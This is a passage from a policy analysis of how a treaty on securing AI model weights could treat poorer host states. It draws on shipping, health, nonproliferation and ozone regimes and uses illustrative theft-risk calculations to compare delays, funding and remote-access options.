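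The case would be harder if the host state's own public laboratory had trained the model, because the state would be both operator and supervisor. A lack of money would then weaken the laboratory's security as well as the state's inspections. The state would have to do what it could and seek help, perhaps by storing the weights at a secure site abroad. Under the articles, a state that cannot fully prevent harm must reduce its likelihood "to the lowest point". That might mean deleting the weights, but the articles do not clearly require a state to give up a lawful activity, and affected states have no right to veto it.

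If the host licenses the American company's site, has it audited and asks for help, it has probably met its duty even if a leading intelligence service steals the weights. A rich state with the same site might not have met its duty if its own security service could have detected the spies but never looked. People harmed by misuse of the weights would therefore have a weaker claim against the poorer host, however great their losses.

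## How have other safety regimes answered requests for special terms?

Negotiators of a treaty on model weights would have to decide how strict the standard is, when it applies and who pays. Earlier negotiators faced the same choices over ships, epidemics, weapons materials and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Poorer states mostly obtained more time or a promise of help, seldom a lower standard.

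### Ships under any flag

Shipowners can register their ships in countries where they don't live. In 2018 Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands had about 42% of the world's registered shipping but less than 0.1% of its economic output, according to InfluenceMap (2018). If ships registered in poorer countries had lighter rules, an owner in Hamburg or Tokyo could get those rules simply by registering a ship there.

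The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses a principle called "no more favourable treatment". Countries that have joined MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, must apply its rules to all foreign ships in their ports, including ships registered in countries that have not joined. An owner therefore gains little by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty.

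This principle clashed with the climate principle when IMO members began to regulate greenhouse gases. Under a proposed efficiency standard, each new ship would receive a rating in grams of carbon dioxide per tonne of cargo per mile. The maximum rating would fall to 10% below the average of earlier ships from 2015, 20% below from 2020 and 30% below from 2025.

IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its sixty-second session* (2011) includes the delegates' statements. India argued that only the industrial countries had specific commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, and that the IMO could not use its own equal-treatment rule to get around this. China opposed the standard because it did not reflect common but differentiated responsibilities. Australia replied that this principle belonged to another body and that exempting some flags would defeat the purpose of the rule.

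The objectors also had practical requests. Chile wanted more time to study the economic effects, and a commitment from developed countries to provide technical cooperation. Brazil complained that it had received no assurances about technology transfer, and Saudi Arabia wanted any transfers to be measurable.

In July 2011 the standard passed by 49 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to Transport & Environment (2011), a European campaign group. MercoPress' *IMO agrees mandatory energy efficiency measures for international shipping* (2011) reported 48 votes in favour. China, Brazil, Chile, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait voted against. India, South Africa and Cuba could not vote because they had not joined MARPOL's annex on air pollution, so the margin overstates how widely developing countries supported the rule.

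The objectors obtained a waiver that let a flag state excuse a new ship from the limit if the owner ordered it before 2017 and took delivery before July 2019. Any flag state could grant the waiver, Norway as well as Nigeria, so the delay was available to everyone. The Clean Shipping Coalition, an environmental group, feared that owners would rush to register new ships in states willing to grant it. But the waiver was less tempting because an owner who used it would have a less efficient ship to run or sell for the next 25 years or so.

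Ships delivered since mid-2019 have not qualified for the waiver. IMO's *EEDI database Review of status of technological development* (2024) describes a database with 9,473 entries, so the standard is in wide use. The number of entries can't show how many owners used the waiver while it was available. It also can't show how much fuel the rule saved, because owners also order efficient ships when fuel is expensive.

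The objectors also obtained a clause on technical cooperation, which requires governments to provide support, "as appropriate", to states that ask for help, especially developing ones. Members argued for two years about how to implement it. According to Transport & Environment's *IMO opens the door to reduce shipping emissions*, the dispute blocked progress on other measures to cut ships' emissions.

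IMO member states settled the dispute with a resolution, *Promotion of Technical Co-operation and Transfer of Technology* (2013), which cites both the equal-treatment principle and the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. They asked the IMO to help developing countries obtain efficient technology and find funding, and created an expert group to list the technologies and the obstacles to sharing them. But the resolution specifies no amount of funding, and any transfer must respect patents and be on mutually agreed terms. It acknowledges the developing countries' principle but does not change the requirements for any ship.

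### A carbon price for ships

In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which IMO (2025) describes as a global fuel standard combined with a price on emissions. It would have applied to large ships under any flag. Owners whose fuel caused too much pollution would have had to buy "remedial units", and a fund would have used the proceeds to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

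CE Delft, a Dutch research consultancy, had earlier compared this kind of scheme, with its uniform charge, to one that varies the charge by country. Varying the charge would barely affect poorer countries' import costs but would leave room for evasion. A uniform charge would cover more emissions but make imports more expensive for developing countries, and careful design could remove only part of that added cost.

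The fund might not have covered the rest. In a comment carried by Sea and Job, University College London expected the framework to raise about $11–12 billion a year, which it judged too little to both support early use of clean fuels and meet developing countries' needs. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD (2025), thought the revenue could make an important contribution but shipping would need much more investment.

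Resistance to the framework had little to do with poor countries' flags. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked adoption in October 2025, and members postponed the decision for a year. When they met again in London on 30 November 2026, most countries supported the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The supporters included small island states, as well as China and Brazil, which had opposed the efficiency standard in 2011. Most of the opponents were oil producers.

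IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) announced an adoption session for 4 December, subject to confirmation, but the session did not take place. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that members instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, and the first compliance period would start in 2030.

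The outline is weaker than the framework. It starts with one set of targets instead of two and gives no figures for them. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects rather than pay into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that companies would choose profitable projects and that small island states would benefit last. Even if the fund survives, weaker targets would raise less money for it.

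Poorer states thus depend on a fund that receives nothing until the rule takes effect. A weight security treaty that paid for guards with fees on AI companies could have the same problem.

### More time to prepare for epidemics

The International Health Regulations are binding rules to prevent disease from spreading across borders. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed the current version in 2005. Every state must have core capacities, such as the laboratories, surveillance and trained staff needed to detect, report and respond to an outbreak. Burundi must have the same capacities as Belgium, because an outbreak that either country misses can spread to others.

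States had until June 2012 to meet the standard. They could get two more years if they showed a need and submitted a plan, and another two in exceptional circumstances. Before the deadline, Burundi told WHO's board that African countries could not possibly meet it, and India asked for an extension, according to People's Health Movement's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. Estonia, speaking for the European Union, also expected many countries to miss the date and asked WHO to help those in need. These states asked for time and help but did not propose a shorter list of capacities.

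A committee reviewed the results in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015):

| Date | Reported meeting the standard | Extensions | Remaining states |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 42 | 118 received two years | 33 |
| November 2014 | 64 | 81 asked for two more | 48, which had not told WHO their plans |

Only 22 more of the 193 states had met the standard after more than two extra years. These figures may be too favourable, since they rely on self-assessments that the committee considered variable in quality. But some of the 48 silent states may have met the standard without reporting it.

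The second extension was supposed to be exceptional, but the committee recommended granting it to every state that asked. WHO would only note whether a state had supplied an adequate plan. The committee said progress was held back partly by limited support for the weakest countries and by a focus on extending deadlines instead of building capacities. States had asked for more time because of wars, natural disasters, staff shortages and lack of money, and two more years would resolve few of these problems.

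By the time the committee met in November 2014, Ebola had been spreading in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone for almost a year. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. The extensions alone do not explain the death toll, because a stricter deadline would not have built laboratories in some of the world's poorest countries, two of which were recovering from civil wars.

Nigeria's response to Ebola shows what a developing country could do with capacity built in advance. When an infected traveller reached Lagos in July 2014, health workers traced his contacts using the staff, equipment and emergency centre of the country's polio campaign, which foreign donors had supported. They stopped the outbreak at 20 cases.

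States could get no further extension after 2016. WHO has since relied on annual self-assessments and voluntary visits by outside experts. The duty remains in force, but a state that does not meet it faces no penalty under the regulations.

### The climate principle in the pandemic talks

After COVID-19, some developing countries tried to bring the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities into health law. India proposed adding it to the International Health Regulations, and a February 2023 draft of a separate Pandemic Agreement included it. Under the draft, states with more of the resources needed in a pandemic, such as vaccine factories, should bear a larger share of the responsibility where appropriate.

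The draft's version based duties on states' capability and left out their contribution to the problem. This probably suited poorer states, because a duty based on contribution could have fallen on the country where a virus first spread.

Richer governments resisted including common but differentiated responsibilities in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and negotiators removed the principle before the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025. The final text lists equity and solidarity among its principles, and many of its articles adjust duties to a country's capacities or available resources. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations also refer to equity and solidarity.

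Some differentiation therefore survived in individual duties, but developing countries lost a general principle they could have cited whenever the text was unclear, and perhaps also the implication that rich states owed them something.

They did get some practical help. The Pandemic Agreement provides for a mechanism to coordinate finance. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments, at least half of it as a donation. But when the assembly adopted the agreement, governments could not join until they had settled an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. There is no implementation record yet to show whether the new wording works.

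### Securing weapons materials

UN Security Council resolution 1540 is the closest of the four cases to a duty to secure model weights, because it is meant to keep dangerous materials away from terrorists and smugglers. The council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology abroad.

The resolution binds all UN members. They must outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must account for related materials, protect them physically and control their export. The resolution exempts no country, sets no income threshold and allows no grace period.

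Many developing countries objected that a 15-member council was making law for everyone else, and worried about how it would enforce the rules. Some also pointed out that they would need help. The resolution recognises that states may lack the laws, experience or money to comply, and invites others to assist those that ask, but does not require them to. The committee that oversees the resolution passes requests to possible donors but has no assistance fund.

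All states must take "appropriate effective" measures, a standard vague enough to let them consider the hazard. A country with one veterinary laboratory that stores anthrax needs fewer guards than a country with plants that enrich uranium. But two countries could also protect the same material very differently and both call their measures appropriate.

By 2016, 176 of the UN's 193 members had filed at least one report on what they were doing. Most of the remaining 17 were in Africa. A UN review that year found more progress in prohibiting weapons than in accounting for and securing materials, particularly biological ones. This is unsurprising, since passing a law takes fewer resources than keeping a secure store equipped and staffed every day.

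A national report is weak evidence that a store is secure, but the resolution's record shows that almost every government will accept a common duty on paper, even when help is optional. A weight security treaty would need to define the required level of protection more precisely, or a state could comply by passing a law that nobody enforced.

### Ten extra years for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries more time, and its members later added funding. It first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Developing countries used only about 15% of the world's CFCs and did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to limit damage to the ozone layer that richer countries had mostly caused. The protocol let them postpone each limit by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

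China and India wanted money and technology as well as the delay before they would join. Their membership mattered because hundreds of millions of their people could soon afford refrigerators. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

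The fund paid for specific changes. A refrigerator factory could get equipment to switch to a different coolant, but it would have to pay for any expansion itself. Developing countries hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee, so donors can't make the decisions alone. Under many later agreements, a country received its money in instalments after showing it had met its targets. Donors contributed more than $4 billion over the first three decades.

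Industrial countries ended almost all production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The gap between the two deadlines grew from ten years to fourteen because industrial countries moved theirs forward. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

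The special terms explain only part of the protocol's success. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they found substitutes fairly quickly. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. Negotiators on other problems can't count on cheap substitutes or an effective trade ban. Still, China and India joined only after the parties agreed to create the fund, so the money probably mattered.

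A ten-year delay was tolerable because ozone loss depends on the total amount of these chemicals in the upper atmosphere. Some CFCs stay there for 50 to 100 years, so one country's emissions in any single year make little difference. If a country produces 1% of world emissions and continues at that rate for ten years after everyone else has stopped, it adds a tenth of what the whole world used to emit in one year. This slightly delays the ozone layer's recovery but doesn't prevent it.

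The parties could also detect and correct a violation. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, started to rise after 2012. Scientists measuring the air reported the increase in 2018 and traced roughly half of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

A delay would be much more dangerous for model weights. At the invented 30% annual risk used earlier, thieves would have a 97% chance of obtaining the weights within ten years, and air measurements could not detect the stolen copy.

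Even the ozone delay created a problem that a weight security treaty might share. Because the deadlines differed, factories elsewhere could still make CFCs legally after industrial countries stopped, and smugglers brought cheap supplies to buyers in the United States and Europe.

### Did the standard stay the same?

| Regime | Standard | Deadline | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship efficiency, 2011 | Same for every flag | Waiver for ships delivered before July 2019 | Technical cooperation, no fixed sum | In wide use |
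| Carbon price for ships | Same for every flag in the 2025 draft | New outline starts in 2029 | A fund financed by the charge, now in doubt | Not adopted |
| Health regulations | Same core capacities | 2012, with extensions to 2016 | Encouraged but limited | 64 of 193 states reported meeting it by late 2014 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Shared duties, many adjusted to capacity | Varies by duty | Coordinated finance and a share of medical products | No implementation record yet |
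| Resolution 1540 | Same for all, but vague | No period of grace | Voluntary, on request | 176 of 193 states had reported by 2016 |
| Montreal Protocol | Same eventual phase-out | Ten extra years, fourteen for most CFCs | More than $4 billion | Nearly 99% phased out |

Five of the six regimes in the table formally held every country to the same standard, while the sixth, the Pandemic Agreement, adjusts some duties to each country's capacity. The regimes were less consistent on deadlines and money. Resolution 1540 gave no country extra time, and the shipping waiver was available to rich flag states as well as poor ones.

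Among the regimes with an implementation record, the Montreal Protocol provided the most dependable funding and had the best results. The health regulations gave poorer states plenty of time but little reliable help, and most of them missed even the extended deadline in 2014. This comparison can't isolate the effect of money, because replacing a coolant is easier than building a health system, but it suggests that extra time achieves little when a state lacks the means to use it.

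Some regimes do grant special terms. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from emission limits. In 2011 Saudi Arabia also told the IMO that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, applied the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and that the IMO should follow its example. The aviation agency later created a scheme under which airlines offset some of their emissions. From 2027 the scheme will be mandatory for most large aviation states, but the least developed countries, small islands and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

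The aviation scheme's exemption gives poorer states a lighter duty, but it applies to routes. No airline has to offset emissions from flights to or from an exempt country, and every airline must do so on a covered route, so an airline can't escape the duty by registering its aircraft elsewhere. As with Kyoto, the exemption concerns an additive problem.

In aircraft safety, where one country's failure can kill people from many others, the rules also leave room for lower standards. Any state, rich or poor, that can't meet an international standard may notify the International Civil Aviation Organization and apply its own. But other states have to recognise its safety certificates only if its requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum, and they can keep its aircraft out, which would be harder to do with a stolen AI model.

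Nuclear inspection rules make a different kind of exception, based on hazard. Under a special protocol, countries with very little nuclear material avoid most routine inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The test is the amount of material, not national income, so Monaco qualifies as well as Malawi. If either country acquired enough material, it would need the full inspections.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample that favours powerful countries, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The other members were promised only peaceful nuclear technology. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found that security agreements often use such benefits to attract members, and give the support for peaceful chemistry under the Chemical Weapons Convention as another example. These benefits do not loosen a treaty's ban for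 poorer members.

All members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy any chemical weapons they have. The original deadline was April 2007, and states could get an extension to 2012. Albania, one of the poorest countries in Europe, had a small stockpile and finished in July 2007 with American money and expertise. The United States had a far larger stockpile and did not finish until 2023. The size of the stockpiles explains much more of this difference than the countries' wealth does.

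## Which forms of leniency or help would keep weights secure?

Suppose a middle-income country wants its banks and hospitals to use a restricted model, meaning a closed model whose weights a treaty requires every holder to protect. The foreign company that owns the model is willing to put a copy in a local data centre. The data centre falls well short of the treaty's security standard, and upgrading it would take a year.

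The invented figures from the six-holder example can illustrate the risk of each kind of special treatment. A site that meets the standard has a 2% chance of losing the weights in any one year, and a site that doesn't has a 30% chance.

### Three years at one data centre

| Terms for the host | Chance of theft within three years | The same, if open-weight models overtake the restricted one after twelve months |
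|---|---|---|
| A permanently lower standard | 65.7% | 30% |
| The common standard, due after three years | 65.7% | 30% |
| Weights at once, funded upgrade finished after a year | 32.8% | 30% |
| Funded upgrade first, weights after a year | 4.0% | 0% |
| Standard met from the first day | 5.9% | 2% |

The last column leaves out thefts that happen after anyone can download an equally dangerous model.

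If a lower standard leaves a 30% chance of theft each year, the chance of no theft in three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. A three-year delay carries the same risk until the deadline. After six years, the chance of theft would be 88% under the lower standard and 68% under the delay, with most of the delay's risk coming before the deadline.

If the host waits for the upgrade, the chance falls to about 4%. Only a small part of the reduction comes from holding the weights for two years instead of three, since a site that was secure from the start would have a 5.9% chance over all three.

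These results depend heavily on the 30%. If a lower standard raised the risk only to 5% a year, the three-year chance of theft would be 14%. Governments might accept that risk for a model that could do only modest harm, but then they could lower the standard for that model everywhere.

Twelve months is a cautious assumption for how long open-weight models take to catch up. In October 2026 Barry estimated that they lagged by six to seven months on cyber. If they caught up after seven months, the delay would carry a 19% risk. On Raschka's broader measure, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in December, nearly twice as far as the best Chinese one but still less than half a year. The lower risk figures apply only if the host never receives another restricted model. If the host replaced its model with a new restricted one each year, the chance that thieves stole at least one while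 it was still dangerous would return to 65.7%.

Fast progress also removes the reward for waiting, because after a year of upgrades the host would receive a model no better than one it could download for free. A treaty should therefore provide for certifying the site instead of approving the transfer of one named model, so that a host that passes can receive the newest model immediately.

### Remote use during the wait

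While builders upgrade the site, the country's banks and hospitals could use the model over the internet, which creates no extra copy of the weights to steal. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) calls this structured access. The developer can limit how customers modify the model and enforce rules on its use.

Customers normally pay for this service. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly. Developers could also charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount.

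The provider, or its government, can end the service at any time. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available. It said the order contained no details of the security concern.

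India wanted such models for public services and to find flaws in its software. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," said S. Krishnan, the senior official at its IT ministry, in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). American officials assured him that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". Two days later, IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that some trusted partners had regained access to Mythos.

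In mid-July, India was still negotiating for access to Mythos. Meanwhile, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was testing software with other models, which had about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). The agency had access by early November, Free Press Journal reported in *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. It planned to start slowly, with limited data in an isolated environment.

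India thus got access to a restricted model, apparently without holding the weights, but the process took months and depended on American consent. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that after the June order, the Indian government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. If other governments react similarly, unreliable remote access will create more holder states.

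A treaty could make remote access harder to withdraw. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the think tanks that advise the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A supplier state would object that it must be able to stop a dangerous use immediately. A clause could allow this but require the provider to keep an older model running, as Anthropic did in June.

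### Simpler paperwork and declared gaps

A host with one data centre and three officials shouldn't have to produce as many reports as a country with fifty data centres. The treaty body could supply templates, accept documents in the local language and recognise an audit that another member has already paid for. This would take some of the treaty body's staff time and save the host a good deal of work and expense.

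Simpler paperwork need not change the 2% risk, provided that inspectors still test the site. But some documents are part of the defence. Without a log of who entered the server room, a guard cannot later find out who copied the weights, so the treaty could shorten the report about the log but not abolish the log itself. Large companies might also set up small sites to qualify for the shorter forms. Basing eligibility on the number of sites an operator runs worldwide, instead of the host country's income, would prevent this.

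A host could also declare its gaps and set its own dates for closing them, as with flexibility under the Paris Agreement, but in confidence. Suppose a host that already has the weights closes half its gaps after one year and the rest after two, so that its annual risk of theft falls from 30% to 15% and then 2%. The chance of theft over three years would be 41.7%. If the host makes the same declaration before the weights arrive, the gaps put no weights at risk, and the declaration serves as a building plan and a funding application.

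A host could abuse the procedure by postponing its dates, as countries can under the Paris Agreement, or by exaggerating its gaps to get more money. Inspectors would have to check for both. A poorer state could fairly object to disclosing its weaknesses to a body that richer states dominate when American companies do not publish theirs. The simplest answer is to require the same confidential declaration from every holder.

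### Who pays for guards and equipment?

A fund could pay the extra cost of reaching the standard, as the Multilateral Fund did for refrigerator factories. But unlike a factory, which needs new equipment once, a data centre needs guards and engineers for as long as it holds the weights.

Staff may be harder to supply than equipment. Haydn Belfield writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that employees at the top RAND security levels might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, need permission to travel to conferences, and have to answer questions about their debts, drug use and sex lives. Some of this vetting would be illegal discrimination in the United States if a company did it without a government order. A host may therefore need new laws as well as money.

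Trained people can also leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Security engineers who took a donor-funded six-month course might move to California, so the fund would have to cover competitive salaries too.

Donors as well as recipients can abuse this kind of help. A country that supplies a site's locks, cameras and network equipment is well placed to spy on it. Hosts could reduce this risk by choosing suppliers from several countries and having a third party inspect the equipment. Voters in donor countries may also ask why their taxes should protect a rich company's property. That objection is reasonable when the company wants the local copy for its own profit, but weaker when the treaty depends on the host's membership.

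Under the argument from contribution, the states whose developers created the hazard would pay to secure the weights. Suppose one secure site costs $100 million a year, and developers in three countries have trained six, three and one of the ten models covered by the treaty. Those countries would pay $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. This charge gives developers a reason to split their models between subsidiaries in different countries, or to stay just below the treaty's threshold. It could also encourage a developer to publish a dangerous model, since nobody has to guard open weights, so the treaty would have to keep charging for models after publication.

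The United States and China would probably pay the most under this formula, and both would have reason to resist it. The United States has long objected to anything that implies liability, so it might agree more easily to a fee for each covered model, which its companies could treat as an ordinary business cost.

Other sources of money also have problems. The World Internet Conference proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, and names the Global Environment Facility as a model. But developing countries complained that this facility's slow procedures delayed their climate reports. Dennis and colleagues discuss an "AI growth bond", under which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The income would grow with the industry, but it would also shrink when the industry did badly, even though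 the weights would still be at risk of theft.

### Stricter duties on the supplier

The treaty could instead forbid the developer from sending restricted weights to any uncertified site, and require the developer's home state to enforce the ban. The developer would pay for the upgrade and pass the cost on to its customers. This would suit a poorer government that cannot find out which models run in its data centres.

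A deposit would make the duty stronger. Before delivering the weights, the developer could pay two years of security costs, or $200 million at the illustrative price, into an account controlled by the treaty body. If the developer stopped paying, the deposit would cover the guards' wages while the developer removed the copy.

Belfield also describes chips that would need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, which would let a supplier or treaty body shut down a site that lost its certification. Engineers would have to develop this feature for the most advanced chips. It would not protect weights that somebody had already copied to other hardware.

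The host objects that stricter duties on suppliers give a foreign company and its government a veto. They could refuse a secure site because they disliked the country's foreign policy or wanted to protect a competitor. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could introduce new controls and then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. An independent certificate would help the host only if the treaty also limited the grounds on which a supplier's government could refuse a certified site. The American government would resist such a limit. It would also need new rules to enforce the ban, because it abolished its export category for model weights in November 2026.

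Supplier duties don't cover a model trained by the host's own developer, because no foreign company delivers the weights. The host therefore has to apply the standard itself.

### If the money never arrives

Poorer states have good reason to distrust promises of help. Climate finance reached its $100 billion target two years late. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. They also report that the US export bank provided nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. That total is less than a tenth of the illustrative annual cost of one secure site.

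The order of payment and delivery determines who suffers when a promise fails:

| When the upgrade is finished | Weights delivered at once | Weights delivered after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| After one year, as promised | 32.8% chance of theft | 4.0%, with two years of local use |
| One year late | 52.0% | 2.0%, with one year of local use |
| Not within three years | 65.7% | 0%, with no local use |

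Delivering the weights only after the security help is in place is much safer, but the poorer state goes without them if the richer state fails to provide that help. Donors may find this convenient, because by doing nothing they avoid both the expense of helping and the risk of sharing the weights.

Payment in advance is the best protection against donors paying late or not at all. A treaty could enter into force only once governments have paid an agreed sum into the fund. Late donors could also owe the host something specific, such as free remote use until the site is ready. These terms give donors a reason to finish the upgrade but do not guarantee it, since no court can easily force a powerful state to pay.

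### Is "no weights until secure" a form of exclusion?

A critic could say that the condition restricts dangerous models to the countries that already have them, in the name of safety. Dennis and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an earlier case in which safety restrictions created lasting inequality.

The criticism would be correct if the condition applied only to newcomers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met RAND's level 3. If a treaty had then required level 3 from new hosts but exempted existing holders, it would have barred Malaysia for a weakness that companies in California also had. A fair condition has to cover existing holders from the same day as newcomers, let countries prove that their own methods work, and give refused applicants reasons and a right of appeal.

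The criticism would also be correct if the wait never ended. A country that cannot raise the money for the upgrade is excluded in practice, however fair the test is. Even so, handing over the weights would be a poor remedy, because a theft could also harm people in other poor countries. It would be better to reduce the burden of waiting.

Several countries could share one certified site. T7 recommends shared or jointly governed infrastructure, and Dennis and colleagues describe pools of computing power modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. If five countries each held a copy for two years at a 2% annual risk of theft, the chance of losing at least one would be 18.3%. One shared copy would have a 4% chance of being stolen, and the countries would split the cost of one set of guards. But employees from five countries give spies more people to recruit, and four countries would depend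 on the host to keep the site running.

An open-weight model is another substitute, and no foreign government can switch it off. Cheung and Wang report that Africa and Latin America have taken up Chinese models quickly, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. According to Epoch AI, the best open models trail by about four months in general ability, so a hospital may lose little by using one for a year, though a cybersecurity agency may lose more. Open models will also become a worse substitute if China stops publishing its strongest models.

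### What waiting states could get in return

Research on benefit sharing, or spreading the gains from AI internationally, suggests several possible incentives. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the frontier of AI to a safety treaty. Supplier states may also gain if sharing brings their companies new customers.

The research does not treat security as an obstacle to fairness. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine the redistribution of economic gains and the transfer of technology with a third aim, preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A state that waits for weights could therefore receive other benefits in the meantime:

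- **Computing power.** Donors could pay for time on cloud computers. They can increase or withdraw it as needs change, which makes it flexible but also gives them leverage.
- **Public models and data.** The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests that India's national supercomputers could host multilingual models for partner countries and train their developers.
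- **Specialised applications.** A system that reads X-rays or predicts crop disease can be useful without giving anyone much help with a cyberattack.
- **Money.** The recipient can spend cash on whatever it needs most, including things unrelated to AI.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and specialised applications, which are useful and carry little risk. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so credits for an advanced model might mostly benefit those who already have good access.

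These returns would be worth most to a waiting host if they began on the day it accepted the security condition. They should not depend on unrelated favours, such as votes at the UN. Some may also be redundant, because a government gets nothing for waiting if market competition would have brought cheap AI services to the country anyway.

### A sample clause

A short article could set a common standard, a condition for holding weights and a right to help:

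> **Security of covered weights.** Each Party shall ensure that covered weights on its territory have the protection that the Annex requires for that model. This requirement shall depend on what the model can do and shall be the same for every Party. No Party shall allow anyone to store or run covered weights on its territory unless the Agency has certified the site. This applies equally to sites that held such weights before this treaty entered into force. A Party that cannot meet the protection requirement alone has a right to equipment, staff and training from the Fund, and the Agency shall decide on each request within 90 days. If help is late or insufficient, the protection and certification requirements continue to apply. While a Party is preparing a site, the Party where the developer is based shall allow remote use of the model and shall give 60 days' notice before suspending that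 use, except in an emergency.

The last sentence of paragraph 3 prevents a host from arguing, as Article 4(7) of the UNFCCC allowed, that its duty begins only when the money arrives. Paragraph 4 offers a continuity right like the one T7 wants. But it probably would not have helped India in June 2026, because the US government cited national security and could have called the situation an emergency.

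The right to help depends on how well the Fund is financed, but the clause does not say who must contribute or how much. This leaves open the old dispute over whether states should pay for their part in creating the hazard or simply because they are rich. Adding a formula would settle the dispute in the text, but some governments might then refuse to sign.

Paragraph 2 could also drive away the states that matter most. If the Annex required level 5 for the most dangerous models, the leading American companies would have to shut those models down, because the task force writing the standard does not expect companies to be able to reach level 5 before 2028 or 2029. The United States would probably insist on a lower level or a grace period. A lower level would at least apply equally to every state, but a grace period for existing holders would delay the duty for rich states and carry the same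 risk of theft as a delay for poor ones.

Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping would also remain, because someone would still have to write the Annex and run the Agency. The difficulty is greatest for a country that trains its own model. A developer in India would create covered weights there, so its site would need a certificate before training finished. Foreign inspectors could then delay India's national model, and the Indian government would have to trust that they were worried about theft rather than competition.

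The clause also does not cover a government that steals the weights itself. Even if the Agency certified the locks, the guards and the network, the host's intelligence service could still order an engineer to hand over the weights.
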